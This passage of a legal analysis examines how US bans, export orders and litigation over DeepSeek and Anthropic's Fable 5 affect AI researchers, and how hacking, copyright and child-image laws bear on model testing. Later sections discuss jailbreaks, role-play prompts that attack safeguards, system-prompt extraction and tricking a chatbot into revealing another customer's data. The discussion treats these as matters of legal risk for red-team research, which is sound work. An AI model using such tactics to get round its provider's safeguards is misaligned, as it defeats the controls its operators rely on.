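The question that matters most to many AI researchers is whether a ban covers a model they download and run themselves. The Texas case did not raise it, because nobody can download TikTok and run the whole service alone. A professor at a Texas university might download DeepSeek's weights from an American website and run them on a university server with no internet connection. A ban on the DeepSeek "app" might not cover this, but a ban on its "products" or "technology" probably would. She should get a written answer before she starts, because the penalties for breaking North Texas's security policies include dismissal.

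If the ban covers the weights, her constitutional claim is stronger than Vickery's. Pitman upheld the TikTok ban because data might reach the Chinese government, but a server with no internet connection can't send data there. He also relied on professors being able to use TikTok on their personal devices, but DeepSeek's largest models need several specialised chips, which few professors have at home. She could rent computing power from a commercial provider, although for a long study that could cost more than she can afford.

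She could also argue that the ban is unreasonable given the purpose of the property, because a university buys a research server so its staff can do research on it. Governments sometimes lose under this test. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on political clothing inside polling places because the state could not explain clearly which clothes it covered.

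Texas would answer that there are dangers besides data collection. A model might write code with hidden flaws, or a student might copy an altered version onto a connected machine. These risks are plausible, and the state's rule only has to be reasonable. If the judge follows Pitman, the professor will probably lose on the chatbot and have perhaps an even chance on the isolated weights.

Her chances improve if the judge uses the employee-speech rules instead, especially in New York. In *Heim v. Daniel* (2023), the appeals court that covers the state held that *Garcetti* does not apply to scholarship. The professor still lost, because the court let his university decide which kind of economics it preferred. A governor who bans a model for security reasons is not making that kind of academic judgment, so the state would have to defend the ban on its merits. In Virginia, the same claim would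 probably fail under *Urofsky*.

### Research exceptions in federal rules

The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies on 24 July 2026 to stop buying DeepSeek products and to remove them from their systems, and published the order in October. This is the main federal ban, and it does not mention universities. It also does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

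The federal ban on DeepSeek can affect universities that do contract work for the government. Under standard contract clauses, contractors may not use DeepSeek in work for civilian agencies. They must check whether they have already done so and report anything they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Universities receive much of their federal research money as grants, which these clauses generally do not govern. But a laboratory that tests models under contract for a civilian agency could not include DeepSeek without an exception.

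The civilian order also covers other companies' products if they were built with DeepSeek's technology, so an American model trained further from DeepSeek's weights could be banned too. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes the civilian order as broader in this respect than the separate orders issued by the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence.

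The civilian order has no separate exception for research. An agency can request an exception on grounds such as a mission-critical need or the national interest, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). It has to name the product, justify the request and describe how it will reduce the risks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then approves or refuses the request in writing. A professor can't apply directly, so she has to persuade the agency that funds her to apply. Agencies had 60 days from 24 July to do so, and that deadline passed four weeks before the order was published on 20 October.

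Congress did require a research exception to its DeepSeek ban for intelligence agencies. Under the law, which AGORA's database of AI laws lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, the Director of National Intelligence must set standards for removing the DeepSeek application from national security systems. Those standards must include exceptions for national security purposes and for research, and rules to limit the risk when someone uses one. The law lets the director decide who approves a project and what counts as research.

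This exception covers very few academics, because the ban applies only to systems that intelligence agencies run or that others run for them. The ban also covers only the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service. A separate copy of the weights on an isolated machine might fall outside the ban, and a researcher using it would then not need the exception.

The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the restrictions to AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and Senate in June 2025 (The Independent, *Bipartisan bill seeks to ban Chinese AI from federal agencies*, 2025). The sponsors listed research among the exceptions. According to MeriTalk's *Congress Moves to Block CCP-Linked AI From US Agencies*, an agency would first need approval from both Congress and the White House budget office. If so, few agencies would seek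 approval for a single experiment, and the exception would mostly serve large government testing programmes.

In a joint report published in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China recommended banning Chinese AI models from federal systems and federal contract work. This would extend the DeepSeek restrictions to companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises the report's 12 recommendations and doesn't mention an exception for research. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the committees also called for shared facilities for evaluating models, but as part of a plan to develop American open-weight models.

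A contract ban of that kind would need a research exception if Congress wants outside laboratories to keep testing Chinese models for the government. The committees warned that these models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. They also cited a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. Without an exception, the institute could not hire a university laboratory to check that finding by testing the model.

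## Who can sue over an order addressed to the provider

Texas told its professors directly what they could not do on state equipment, but Commerce sent the June order to Anthropic. American researchers lost access to Fable 5 even though the order did not cover them and no official had contacted them. Before a court will consider whether the order violated an American researcher's rights, the researcher has to prove standing by showing that she was injured, that the order caused the injury, and that a ruling in her favor would likely remedy it. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court said this is usually "substantially more difficult" for someone the government has not regulated, because her case depends on how someone else reacted to the government's action.

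### An American outside the order's terms

A researcher who loses a tool in the middle of a study suffers a real injury, but the government would point out that she could still use Opus 4.8. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, said in *Consumer Federation of America v. FCC* (2003) that people who can't buy a product they want may have an injury even if they could buy a substitute. A researcher who studies Fable 5 itself has no substitute.

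The researcher does need definite plans to use the model. In *Lujan*, two members of an environmental group had visited Egypt and Sri Lanka and hoped to return to see endangered animals. The Court held that intending to return "some day" was not enough. A researcher who had run half her questions by 12 June is in a much better position than a colleague who had been meaning to try the model.

The government's best argument is that its order didn't cause Americans to lose access, because Commerce required a licence only for foreign nationals and Anthropic decided to cut off Americans as well. A similar argument defeated the plaintiffs in *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization* (1976), where poor patients challenged a tax ruling that let hospitals keep their charitable status while offering less free care. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the hospitals might have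 turned the patients away for reasons unrelated to the ruling.

Anthropic almost certainly cut everyone off the same evening in order to comply. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. for Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* describes the alternative as an almost impossibly intricate system for confirming citizenship. The Supreme Court accepts that the government can cause an injury through another party's predictable reaction. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), it let states challenge a citizenship question on the census because some immigrant households would predictably not respond, even though the law required them to. Anthropic's reaction was lawful and easier to predict than that of those households.

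This argument would have weakened if the order had lasted. After a year, Anthropic might have been able to check passports but decided that it wasn't worth the cost. The government would then have had more reason than in June to blame the company for the continuing shutdown of American accounts.

The remedy is a problem because the order never applied to the researcher, so a ruling that the government may not apply it to her would change nothing. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that judges generally can't block a policy for everyone and may go only as far as the plaintiffs need for complete relief. But the Court recognised that some relief can't be divided. If a judge orders a man to turn down his music, for example, all his neighbours benefit. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, the researcher would argue that she needed the judge to suspend the whole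 order, at least for Fable 5. A cautious judge might instead forbid the government to penalise Anthropic for believing what users said about their nationality, though the company might still have thought that too risky.

She must also show that Anthropic would probably have switched the model back on. The company had said it wanted to, and it started doing so the day after Commerce withdrew the controls. She may not need a sworn statement from Anthropic. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), fuel producers challenged the approval of California's emissions rules for carmakers. The Supreme Court let them sue without evidence from the carmakers about what those companies would do without the rules.

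Under these precedents, an American researcher in the middle of a study probably had standing in June. The one reported customer lawsuit ended before a judge ruled on standing.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that builds drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the federal government in Washington, DC, on 23 June 2026. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion's development team included Canadians working from Canada. The order therefore covered some of Legion's staff, which gave the company a simpler argument on causation than an American researcher working alone would have.

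Legion claimed a "contractual right and license to access and use" Fable 5 and described the model as integral to building and operating its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. MLex's summary mentions no First Amendment claim. Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped enforcement during the case. Anthropic was not a party. Asked about the lawsuit, it repeated that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter, CNA reported.

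The contract helped Legion prove a loss, but it bound only Anthropic, and the government did not owe Legion access to Fable 5. Legion still had to show that the order was unlawful, and the Export Control Reform Act's exemption from ordinary judicial review was an obstacle to at least its Administrative Procedure Act claim.

Legion's complaint called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, reported Legion's claim that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive. Standing requires less than this, but a preliminary injunction requires irreparable harm, and Legion's case for that looks weaker. It had used Fable 5 for three days, and Hua's study suggests that most developers kept working at about their usual pace on an older model. Legion also said that it could never regain competitive ground lost during the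 suspension, but any rival that relied on Fable 5 had also lost access to the model.

Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. No judge had ruled on Legion's standing or its legal theories. A judge might soon have dismissed the case as moot anyway.

An academic with a free account may still be able to sue, even though she has no invoices or lost customers to show a judge. In the Texas TikTok case, Judge Pitman accepted that losing research and teaching is a concrete injury. But she has to make the loss specific, for example by pointing to a half-finished set of tests or a grant that promised results on Fable 5. She also has less left to argue about once access returns, because she mainly wants the model back. A company can put a figure on what it lost, although recovering money from the federal government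 is difficult.

She has a much better basis for a First Amendment claim than Legion, because she can say that the order interrupted her own research and publication, while Legion is a software company that needed a coding tool. That advantage may matter more than her missing invoices, because the export statute rules out most other claims.

### What the provider can claim

Anthropic could easily have shown standing to challenge the June order, which bound it directly. It could probably have raised its customers' rights as well. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men she could not serve, and the judge in *Garcia* let Character Technologies assert its users' right to receive a chatbot's output. Anthropic may therefore be the best plaintiff to assert a researcher's right to read Fable 5's answers.

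But a researcher can't make the company sue. Anthropic negotiated over the June order and accepted binding conditions on its future releases. That may well have been sensible for a company that needs the government's goodwill, but it left users without a court ruling.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had taken the government to court in a different dispute. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the department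 then issued two formal designations under separate statutes, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic in California on 27 August, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public argument about AI safety was protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. As evidence of motive, Lin relied on officials' statements, including Hegseth's complaint that the company had "delivered a master class in arrogance".

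The government answered that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the contract terms quietly. Lin was not persuaded, because restrictions on these uses had been in place for two years while the government praised the product and gave the company a high security clearance. The day after the department finalised the designation, a senior official also emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin further found that the government had denied the company a fair process and that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott it. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

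Anthropic also argued retaliation in its challenge to the other designation, but the appeals court in Washington rejected that challenge on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the supply-chain statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In April, the court had refused to suspend this designation during the case. It described Anthropic's potential losses as a "relatively contained risk" and did not want judges managing how the military obtains AI during an armed conflict. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

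Neither ruling decides whether a user can sue. The designations governed federal purchasing and contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and did not stop the public from using Claude. Lin noted that more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and that one partner had switched to a competing model for a Food and Drug Administration contract. But she treated these facts as evidence of harm to Anthropic and had no reason to consider whether the customers had claims of their own.

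A researcher could cite Lin's ruling to persuade a judge to compare a stated security reason with what officials said and did at the time. But in Washington, where Legion sued, the trial judge would have to follow the appeals court, which was much more willing to trust the government's judgment of risk.

Some of the arguments made for Anthropic don't help researchers, because only the company could bring the claim. EFF (2026) argued that making a company remove its model's guardrails forces the company to express something it rejects. Özden, in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, bases a similar claim on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude on a long written statement of the company's values. He relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Anthropic could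 use the same argument against a researcher who wanted a law requiring it to supply a version with fewer safeguards.

### Researchers from other countries

The June order also cut off Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the two models at the time, according to The Next Web. The institute could not have brought a First Amendment claim, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the Constitution. The Supreme Court held this by five votes to three in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2020), and stated the same rule for foreign citizens outside US territory. The case concerned a law requiring groups that took American money to fight HIV and AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court had already held that the government could not impose this condition on American groups, but it refused to extend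 that protection to their legally separate foreign affiliates.

A researcher in Toronto could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers, since that argument doesn't depend on constitutional rights. The limits on judicial review would be the same as for an American.

Her American co-author has First Amendment rights of his own. He could argue that the order stopped him from working with her and reading the results she would have produced. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting in the 2020 case, thought the dispute was about the American groups' own speech, which the public would associate with their affiliates. The majority answered that the groups had chosen to work through separate foreign organisations, so the co-author would do better to rely on his own losses.

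Foreign researchers inside the United States have First Amendment rights, but the government can threaten their permission to stay. In late August 2026, Judge Noël Wise in California ruled for Stanford's student newspaper, which said that foreign students had stopped writing opinion pieces for fear of deportation. She found that deporting noncitizens for political speech violates the First and Fifth Amendments, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did the Federal Judge Rule on Trump's Deportation of Noncitizens*, which relayed a Politico report.

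The case closest to AI researchers' work is *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), brought by the group that lost the Texas TikTok case. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced visa restrictions on foreigners he considered responsible for censoring Americans. That December, the State Department reportedly told consular officers to look for visa applicants who had worked in fact-checking, content moderation, or "trust and safety", the industry's term for protecting users from abuse. Rubio then barred five people from the country, including the leaders of two of the coalition's member organisations. One of them, Imran Ahmed, was a lawful permanent resident. Someone who tests whether chatbots produce disinformation could easily fall into the same categories.

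The government argued that the coalition had no standing because the policy did not regulate it or directly interfere with its core activities, and that any harm came from its members' own choice to withdraw. Judge James Boasberg of the federal trial court in Washington thought the point about members' choices had "some force, but not enough". Foreign members had refused to put their names on the coalition's main research report. The coalition had suspended its events in the United States and split its annual summit in two, at a cost of tens of thousands of dollars, so that nobody had to cross a border. Boasberg found the members' reaction predictable because Rubio had publicly warned others in the field to "reverse course".

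He also had to distinguish *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that groups opposed to an abortion drug could not create standing by spending money to campaign against it. The coalition had instead spent money to keep its existing work going. An association of AI testers would need to show something similar, such as that it had to redesign a joint study because an order cut off half its members.

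On the merits, Boasberg found that the policy probably discriminated by viewpoint, since it threatened people who wanted more content moderation but not those who wanted less. The government relied on *Mandel*, the case about the Belgian Marxist, to argue that he should not look behind its reasons. He answered that *Mandel* did not settle a challenge to a policy that also burdened an American organisation and reached people already living in the country. He added that the policy would probably fail even *Mandel*'s lenient test, because officials could not make private research a legitimate ground for exclusion by calling it censorship.

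On 14 July 2026, he suspended the policy for everyone it covered, using a power in the Administrative Procedure Act that *CASA* does not limit. In the most recent ruling, on 4 November, the court agreed with the coalition that the suspension covers paragraph 8, a disputed part of the policy, according to the docket on the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* page.

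The ruling gives AI researchers a useful model for proving standing, but challenging an export order would be harder. The June order did not target anyone's opinions, and the Export Control Reform Act removes the power Boasberg used to suspend the visa policy. He also based standing on the coalition's own losses, so he did not decide whether being unable to hear from foreign colleagues gave its American members standing.

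### Pressure without an order

Officials can also pressure a provider without issuing an order, and *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) is the classic case. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited the distributors to see what they had done. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court treated the scheme as an unlawful prior restraint.

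In *Bantam Books*, four publishers sued over notices that the commission had sent to a distributor. The Court let them sue, partly because a distributor that loses a few titles has little reason to go to court. A researcher could argue that an AI company that would rather keep officials happy also has little reason to sue. But unlike the publishers, who were defending their own books, she would be defending her access to a company's product.

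In *Vullo*, the gun-rights association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court said that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not use threats to punish or suppress speech through a private company. To distinguish persuasion from threats, judges consider the official's tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

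*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it can be to prove that such pressure caused the harm. Two states and five social-media users said that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that the plaintiffs lacked standing to seek an injunction. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating posts and had begun doing so before much of the contact with officials. The plaintiffs could not link particular restrictions to pressure from particular officials, or show that such pressure was likely to lead to restrictions on them again.

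*Murthy* also limits who can sue as a listener. The Court said that a listener needs a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker", and cited the professors who had invited Mandel. A researcher partway through a Fable 5 study has a specific connection to the model, but she would have to persuade a judge that a model can count as a speaker for this purpose. Someone who merely wanted to read the model's answers would find it very hard to sue under this rule.

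These cases matter because the government now reviews new models partly by agreement. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models to the government. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials said Chinese companies' open-weight models would not be tested under the new safety framework. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that the framework might stay private.

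Suppose a company submits a model, talks to officials for a month and then releases it without the access it had planned for outside testers. If officials persuaded the company by explaining a risk, a researcher has no claim against the government. If they threatened an export order unless the company dropped the access, the pressure looks more like that in *Vullo*, and after June any company would take such a threat seriously. Even then, the researcher would have to show that officials were trying to suppress speech, and the officials would probably say they were worried about hacking. She would also have to prove that the threat changed the company's decision, which would be hard if the discussions were confidential.

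Lists of approved users raise a similar problem. A university laboratory that was using Mythos 5 but was left off Lutnick's list in late June could have blamed the government for its loss of access. A laboratory that had never had access could not, because Anthropic had been choosing the model's users from the start. If officials now only advise Anthropic on those choices, a rejected researcher has to prove that their advice, rather than the company's own judgment, kept her out.

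The researcher's case would be strongest if an official had pressured the provider about her personally. For example, an official might email the provider about her critical paper and mention the provider's pending licence, and the provider might close her account the next day. Her position would then be much like that of the gun-rights association, with the provider in the place of the insurers. Without the email, she would probably lose, as the users in *Murthy* did.

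A lawsuit over government records could make such evidence easier to find. A nonprofit ethics watchdog has sued the administration for failing to hand over information about what the group calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for advanced AI models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a federal agency for records and sue if it refuses, because the refusal itself counts as an injury. A researcher could therefore request emails that mention her without proving she had lost access to anything. But agencies may withhold classified material and companies' confidential business information, and records about unreleased AI models are likely to contain both.

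## Laws that can make the testing itself unlawful

A researcher with secure access to Fable 5 can still break the law by the way she tests the model, or by getting it to produce something that is a crime to create. Many testers overestimate the reach of American hacking and copyright law, but not the strictness of the law on sexual images of children.

### Hacking and the closed gate

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or by going beyond the access one has. It creates both criminal and civil liability (Gibson Dunn, 2021). A first offence carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or took information worth more than $5,000. A company that sues must usually show that it lost at least $5,000 within a year.

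For years, the Justice Department argued that people exceeded their access when they used a computer for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but department policy forbade private searches. The Court overturned his conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett described the test as "a gates-up-or-down inquiry" (quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*). A person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area of it such as a folder or database. If she can, this statute does not punish her for entering with a bad motive.

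Suppose a provider's terms forbid users to attack its safeguards, and a tester with a paid account does so with prompts disguised as role-play. She has broken the terms and may lose the account. But under *Van Buren* she probably hasn't committed a hacking offence, because the company gave her the account and she used the model through the usual channel.

The provider could reply that its safeguards are a gate, and that a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get past them, forces it open. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the Court did not say how a wrongdoer must get around a gate. The Court also left open whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. Still, the gate argument fits most jailbreaks badly, because the Act's rule on exceeding access concerns information in a computer that the user may not obtain, and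 a model's answer doesn't exist until the user asks for it.

The argument is stronger when the model already has the information. For example, many providers give a model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which some testers try to make it reveal. A tester has a much weaker defence if she tricks a customer-service chatbot into looking up another customer's file and showing it to her, because nobody gave her access to that part of the database.

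### A new account after a suspension

A tester who opens a second account after a suspension takes a greater risk. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power collected its users' social-media data in one place, with their permission. Facebook told Power in writing to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Power switched addresses and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms does not by itself violate the Act, but that continuing to access the site after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission can. It added that enlisting someone else to gain access does not excuse the violation.

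That ruling binds federal trial courts in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. It came before *Van Buren* but is easy to reconcile with it, since a suspension looks like a closed gate. The tester could answer that an automated suspension notice is less explicit than a lawyer's letter, and that the company still lets anyone sign up. These arguments are reasonable for someone who misunderstood the notice, but less convincing for someone who signs up again under another name and with another credit card.

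It would be safer for a colleague with her own account to repeat the study independently. If she runs the suspended researcher's prompts for him instead, a court might see her as the kind of helper described in *Power Ventures*.

A company suing over a small study might struggle to prove its loss. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court read the Act's definition of "loss" as focused on technological harms, such as corrupted files, and a few hundred prompts through an ordinary account do no such damage. But other courts have counted the cost of investigating an intrusion, which can quickly pass the $5,000 threshold.

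### False information in the *Sandvig* case

The most useful rulings for people who test for bias came from a lawsuit that researchers filed before anyone had prosecuted them. To find out whether job websites discriminated by race and gender, the researchers planned to violate the sites' terms by submitting false information, such as profiles of people who did not exist.

In *Sandvig v. Sessions* (2018), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims but let the main free-speech claim go ahead. He thought the First Amendment plausibly protected both collecting the data and telling harmless lies to get it. The government said the law was meant to prevent the theft of information, but it had not shown that punishing such lies would help.

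Two years later, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, Bates avoided the constitutional question. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, he held that the Act "does not criminalize mere terms-of-service violations on consumer websites". That made the researchers' plans lawful, so he dismissed the case as moot. According to EFF, one of his concerns was that a broader reading would turn each website's terms into "a law unto itself". *Another Court Significantly Limits the Scope of Criminal CFAA*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, counted the dismissal as a win for the researchers because they got the reading of the statute they needed.

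The same reasoning should protect someone who poses as a depressed teenager to see how a chatbot responds, because she is giving false information to a service open to the public to learn how it treats people. Other judges don't have to follow Bates's 2020 ruling, though, and it concerned criminal liability. DisputeSoft notes that website owners could still sue to enforce their terms.

### The Justice Department's charging policy

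In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith. The tester must also try to avoid harming anyone and use the findings mainly to make such systems safer.

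A study of whether Fable 5's safeguards can stop it writing attack code probably fits that definition, but a study of whether Fable 5 gives women worse medical advice probably doesn't. The announcement also said that breaking a website's terms is not enough by itself to justify charges, and gave fictional accounts on hiring and housing sites as an example. Bias researchers can rely on that passage more safely than on the one about security research. Neither passage gives much protection to a suspended user, because the policy treats people as unauthorised once they receive clear written notice withdrawing permission.

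The policy only instructs federal prosecutors. Courts do not have to follow it, a later attorney general can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws. According to JD Supra, it also has no effect on civil liability, so a company can still sue. The department's website now labels the announcement as archived and possibly outdated, so a researcher should check the current policy before relying on it.

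### Digital locks and the 2024 petition

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to "circumvent" a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. Decrypting a protected film is the standard example. A copyright owner can claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act. Someone who circumvents a measure wilfully and for profit can go to prison for up to five years, although the criminal penalties do not apply to nonprofit educational institutions. The law also forbids supplying tools made mainly for circumvention.

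Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular uses from the ban on circumvention, but not from the ban on circumvention tools. The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, and in 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new one covering research on bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics asked for a broader exemption for "trustworthiness" research, including studies of discrimination, sexual images and copyright infringement.

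The Justice Department's computer-crime section sent a letter stressing the value of such research. Film and music companies opposed the petition, as did makers of disc-encryption systems, who feared that an exemption for AI systems could also cover Blu-ray players with AI built in.

The Register refused the proposed exemption for AI security research, for reasons that mostly help researchers. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) found the research valuable and probably lawful under copyright law, but concluded that the obstacle was the companies rather than section 1201. The companies could close accounts, limit use or change a model without notice, and an exemption would not prevent this. Suzy Wilson, an official at the office, told IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) that the research "simply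 is not within the scope of 1201".

The office looked at the main barriers that testers had described:

- **Accounts.** A login system is a real access control, and hacking it could violate section 1201. But most trial courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even without permission. The Register applied this to researchers who open new accounts after a ban, while saying that she did not approve of the practice.
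- **Rate limits.** These cap how many questions a user can send in a given time. The Register did not think they controlled access to a work, and thought that software that waits before trying again complies with a limit rather than breaking it.
- **Safeguards.** Filters and safety training let through an almost endless variety of prompts, so they don't lock users out of the system. The model also processes a jailbreak in the same way as any other prompt. The Register concluded that prompting of this kind was unlikely to count as circumvention.

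A researcher who opens a second account probably does not violate section 1201 of copyright law, which prohibits bypassing technical access controls. But she may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits accessing a computer without authorization.

The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, which advises on exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits. But it thought that using a jailbreak to extract a model's system prompt could be circumvention, because the company had trained the model to keep that text secret. NTIA has a point, since somebody wrote the system prompt and may have copyright in it, whereas the model generates an answer about malware on request. The Register replied that the jailbreaks described to her did not seem to bypass any technological measure. A cautious tester would still treat extracting system prompts as the least settled part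 of her work under both laws.

NTIA also believed researchers who said that section 1201 deterred them. The Register wanted an example of a study that someone had dropped because of it, but nobody supplied one. In one study that the petitioners cited, researchers cut back their tests of Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspensions. The image service Midjourney banned a researcher who had shown that it could reproduce film characters, but he opened two more accounts and finished the project. Both companies obstructed research, but none of the researchers said that copyright law had stopped them.

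This standard is hard for the petitioners to meet, since projects that people never start leave little evidence. But the Register also worried that an exemption would imply that testers without one were breaking the law, when they probably weren't. She also had "significant reservations" about letting people bypass controls on someone else's servers, partly because running large AI models costs their owners money.

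The refusal isn't a court ruling, and a company could still sue. But a researcher who received a threatening letter could quote the government's copyright experts in her reply.

### Locked models on a researcher's own device

The Copyright Office considered only services that run on a provider's computers. It noted that researchers had reported no comparable trouble with open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 2, which they could test without an account. Retraining such a model to remove its safeguards is also unlikely to violate section 1201. The Register of Copyrights observed that safety training can wear off even when people retrain a model for harmless reasons, so it hardly works as an access control.

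To study the internal workings of an encrypted model in a phone app, a researcher would have to decrypt it, and section 1201 specifically describes decryption. She could argue that copyright doesn't protect weights, which the courts have not settled, but the app probably also contains ordinary software that it does protect. The existing exemption may cover her if she bought the phone and is looking for security flaws, but probably not if she wants to know whether the model treats accents differently. NTIA asked the Register to read "security flaw" broadly enough to include some biased outputs, and the Register declined.

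This is the best case for a new petition, and the 2024 record did not cover it. The current exemptions took effect on 28 October 2024 and last three years, according to the National Law Review, so the next set is due by October 2027. In the last round, the office took petitions in the summer of the year before its decision. On the same schedule, the time for new petitions would have passed in the summer of 2026.

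### Why *Green* did not open the lock

Researchers have also challenged section 1201 as unconstitutional. Matthew Green, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an engineer, sued in *Green v. Department of Justice*. Green wanted to publish a book with code showing how to get around security systems, and Huang wanted to sell a device that decrypts and edits high-definition video.

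In 2022, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block the law while the case continued. The government had conceded that the law did not forbid Green's book, so he no longer had reason to fear the law. Huang's device was a tool for circumvention, and the court thought he would probably lose because the law targets what circumvention code does rather than what it expresses.

In August 2024, the same court rejected their challenge to the law as a whole, including their arguments that it blocked too much lawful use of copyrighted works and that the exemption process amounted to a licensing system for speech. Another researcher can still claim that section 1201 violates her rights in a particular project, but a court will probably apply intermediate scrutiny. The government's concession about Green's book may be more useful to her. If the law did not forbid an academic's book of working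 code, it is hard to see how it would forbid a paper that describes jailbreaks.

### Outputs that are crimes to create

A tester can usually keep dangerous outputs in a locked file, but not sexual images of children, because creating or possessing them is itself an offence.

American federal law on child sexual abuse images covers photographs of real children, realistic computer-made images and altered pictures of identifiable children. A separate statute covers obscene images of child sexual abuse "of any kind", including cartoons. Producing such an image carries five to twenty years in prison, and possessing one usually carries up to ten. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects computer-made images that involve no real child and are not obscene. This ruling gives a tester little protection, because she can't know in advance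 what images a model will produce.

Neither statute has a general exception for research. A person charged with possession has a defence if she had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This defence may protect a tester who gets such an image by accident. It does not cover producing images, and a systematic test would need far more than two.

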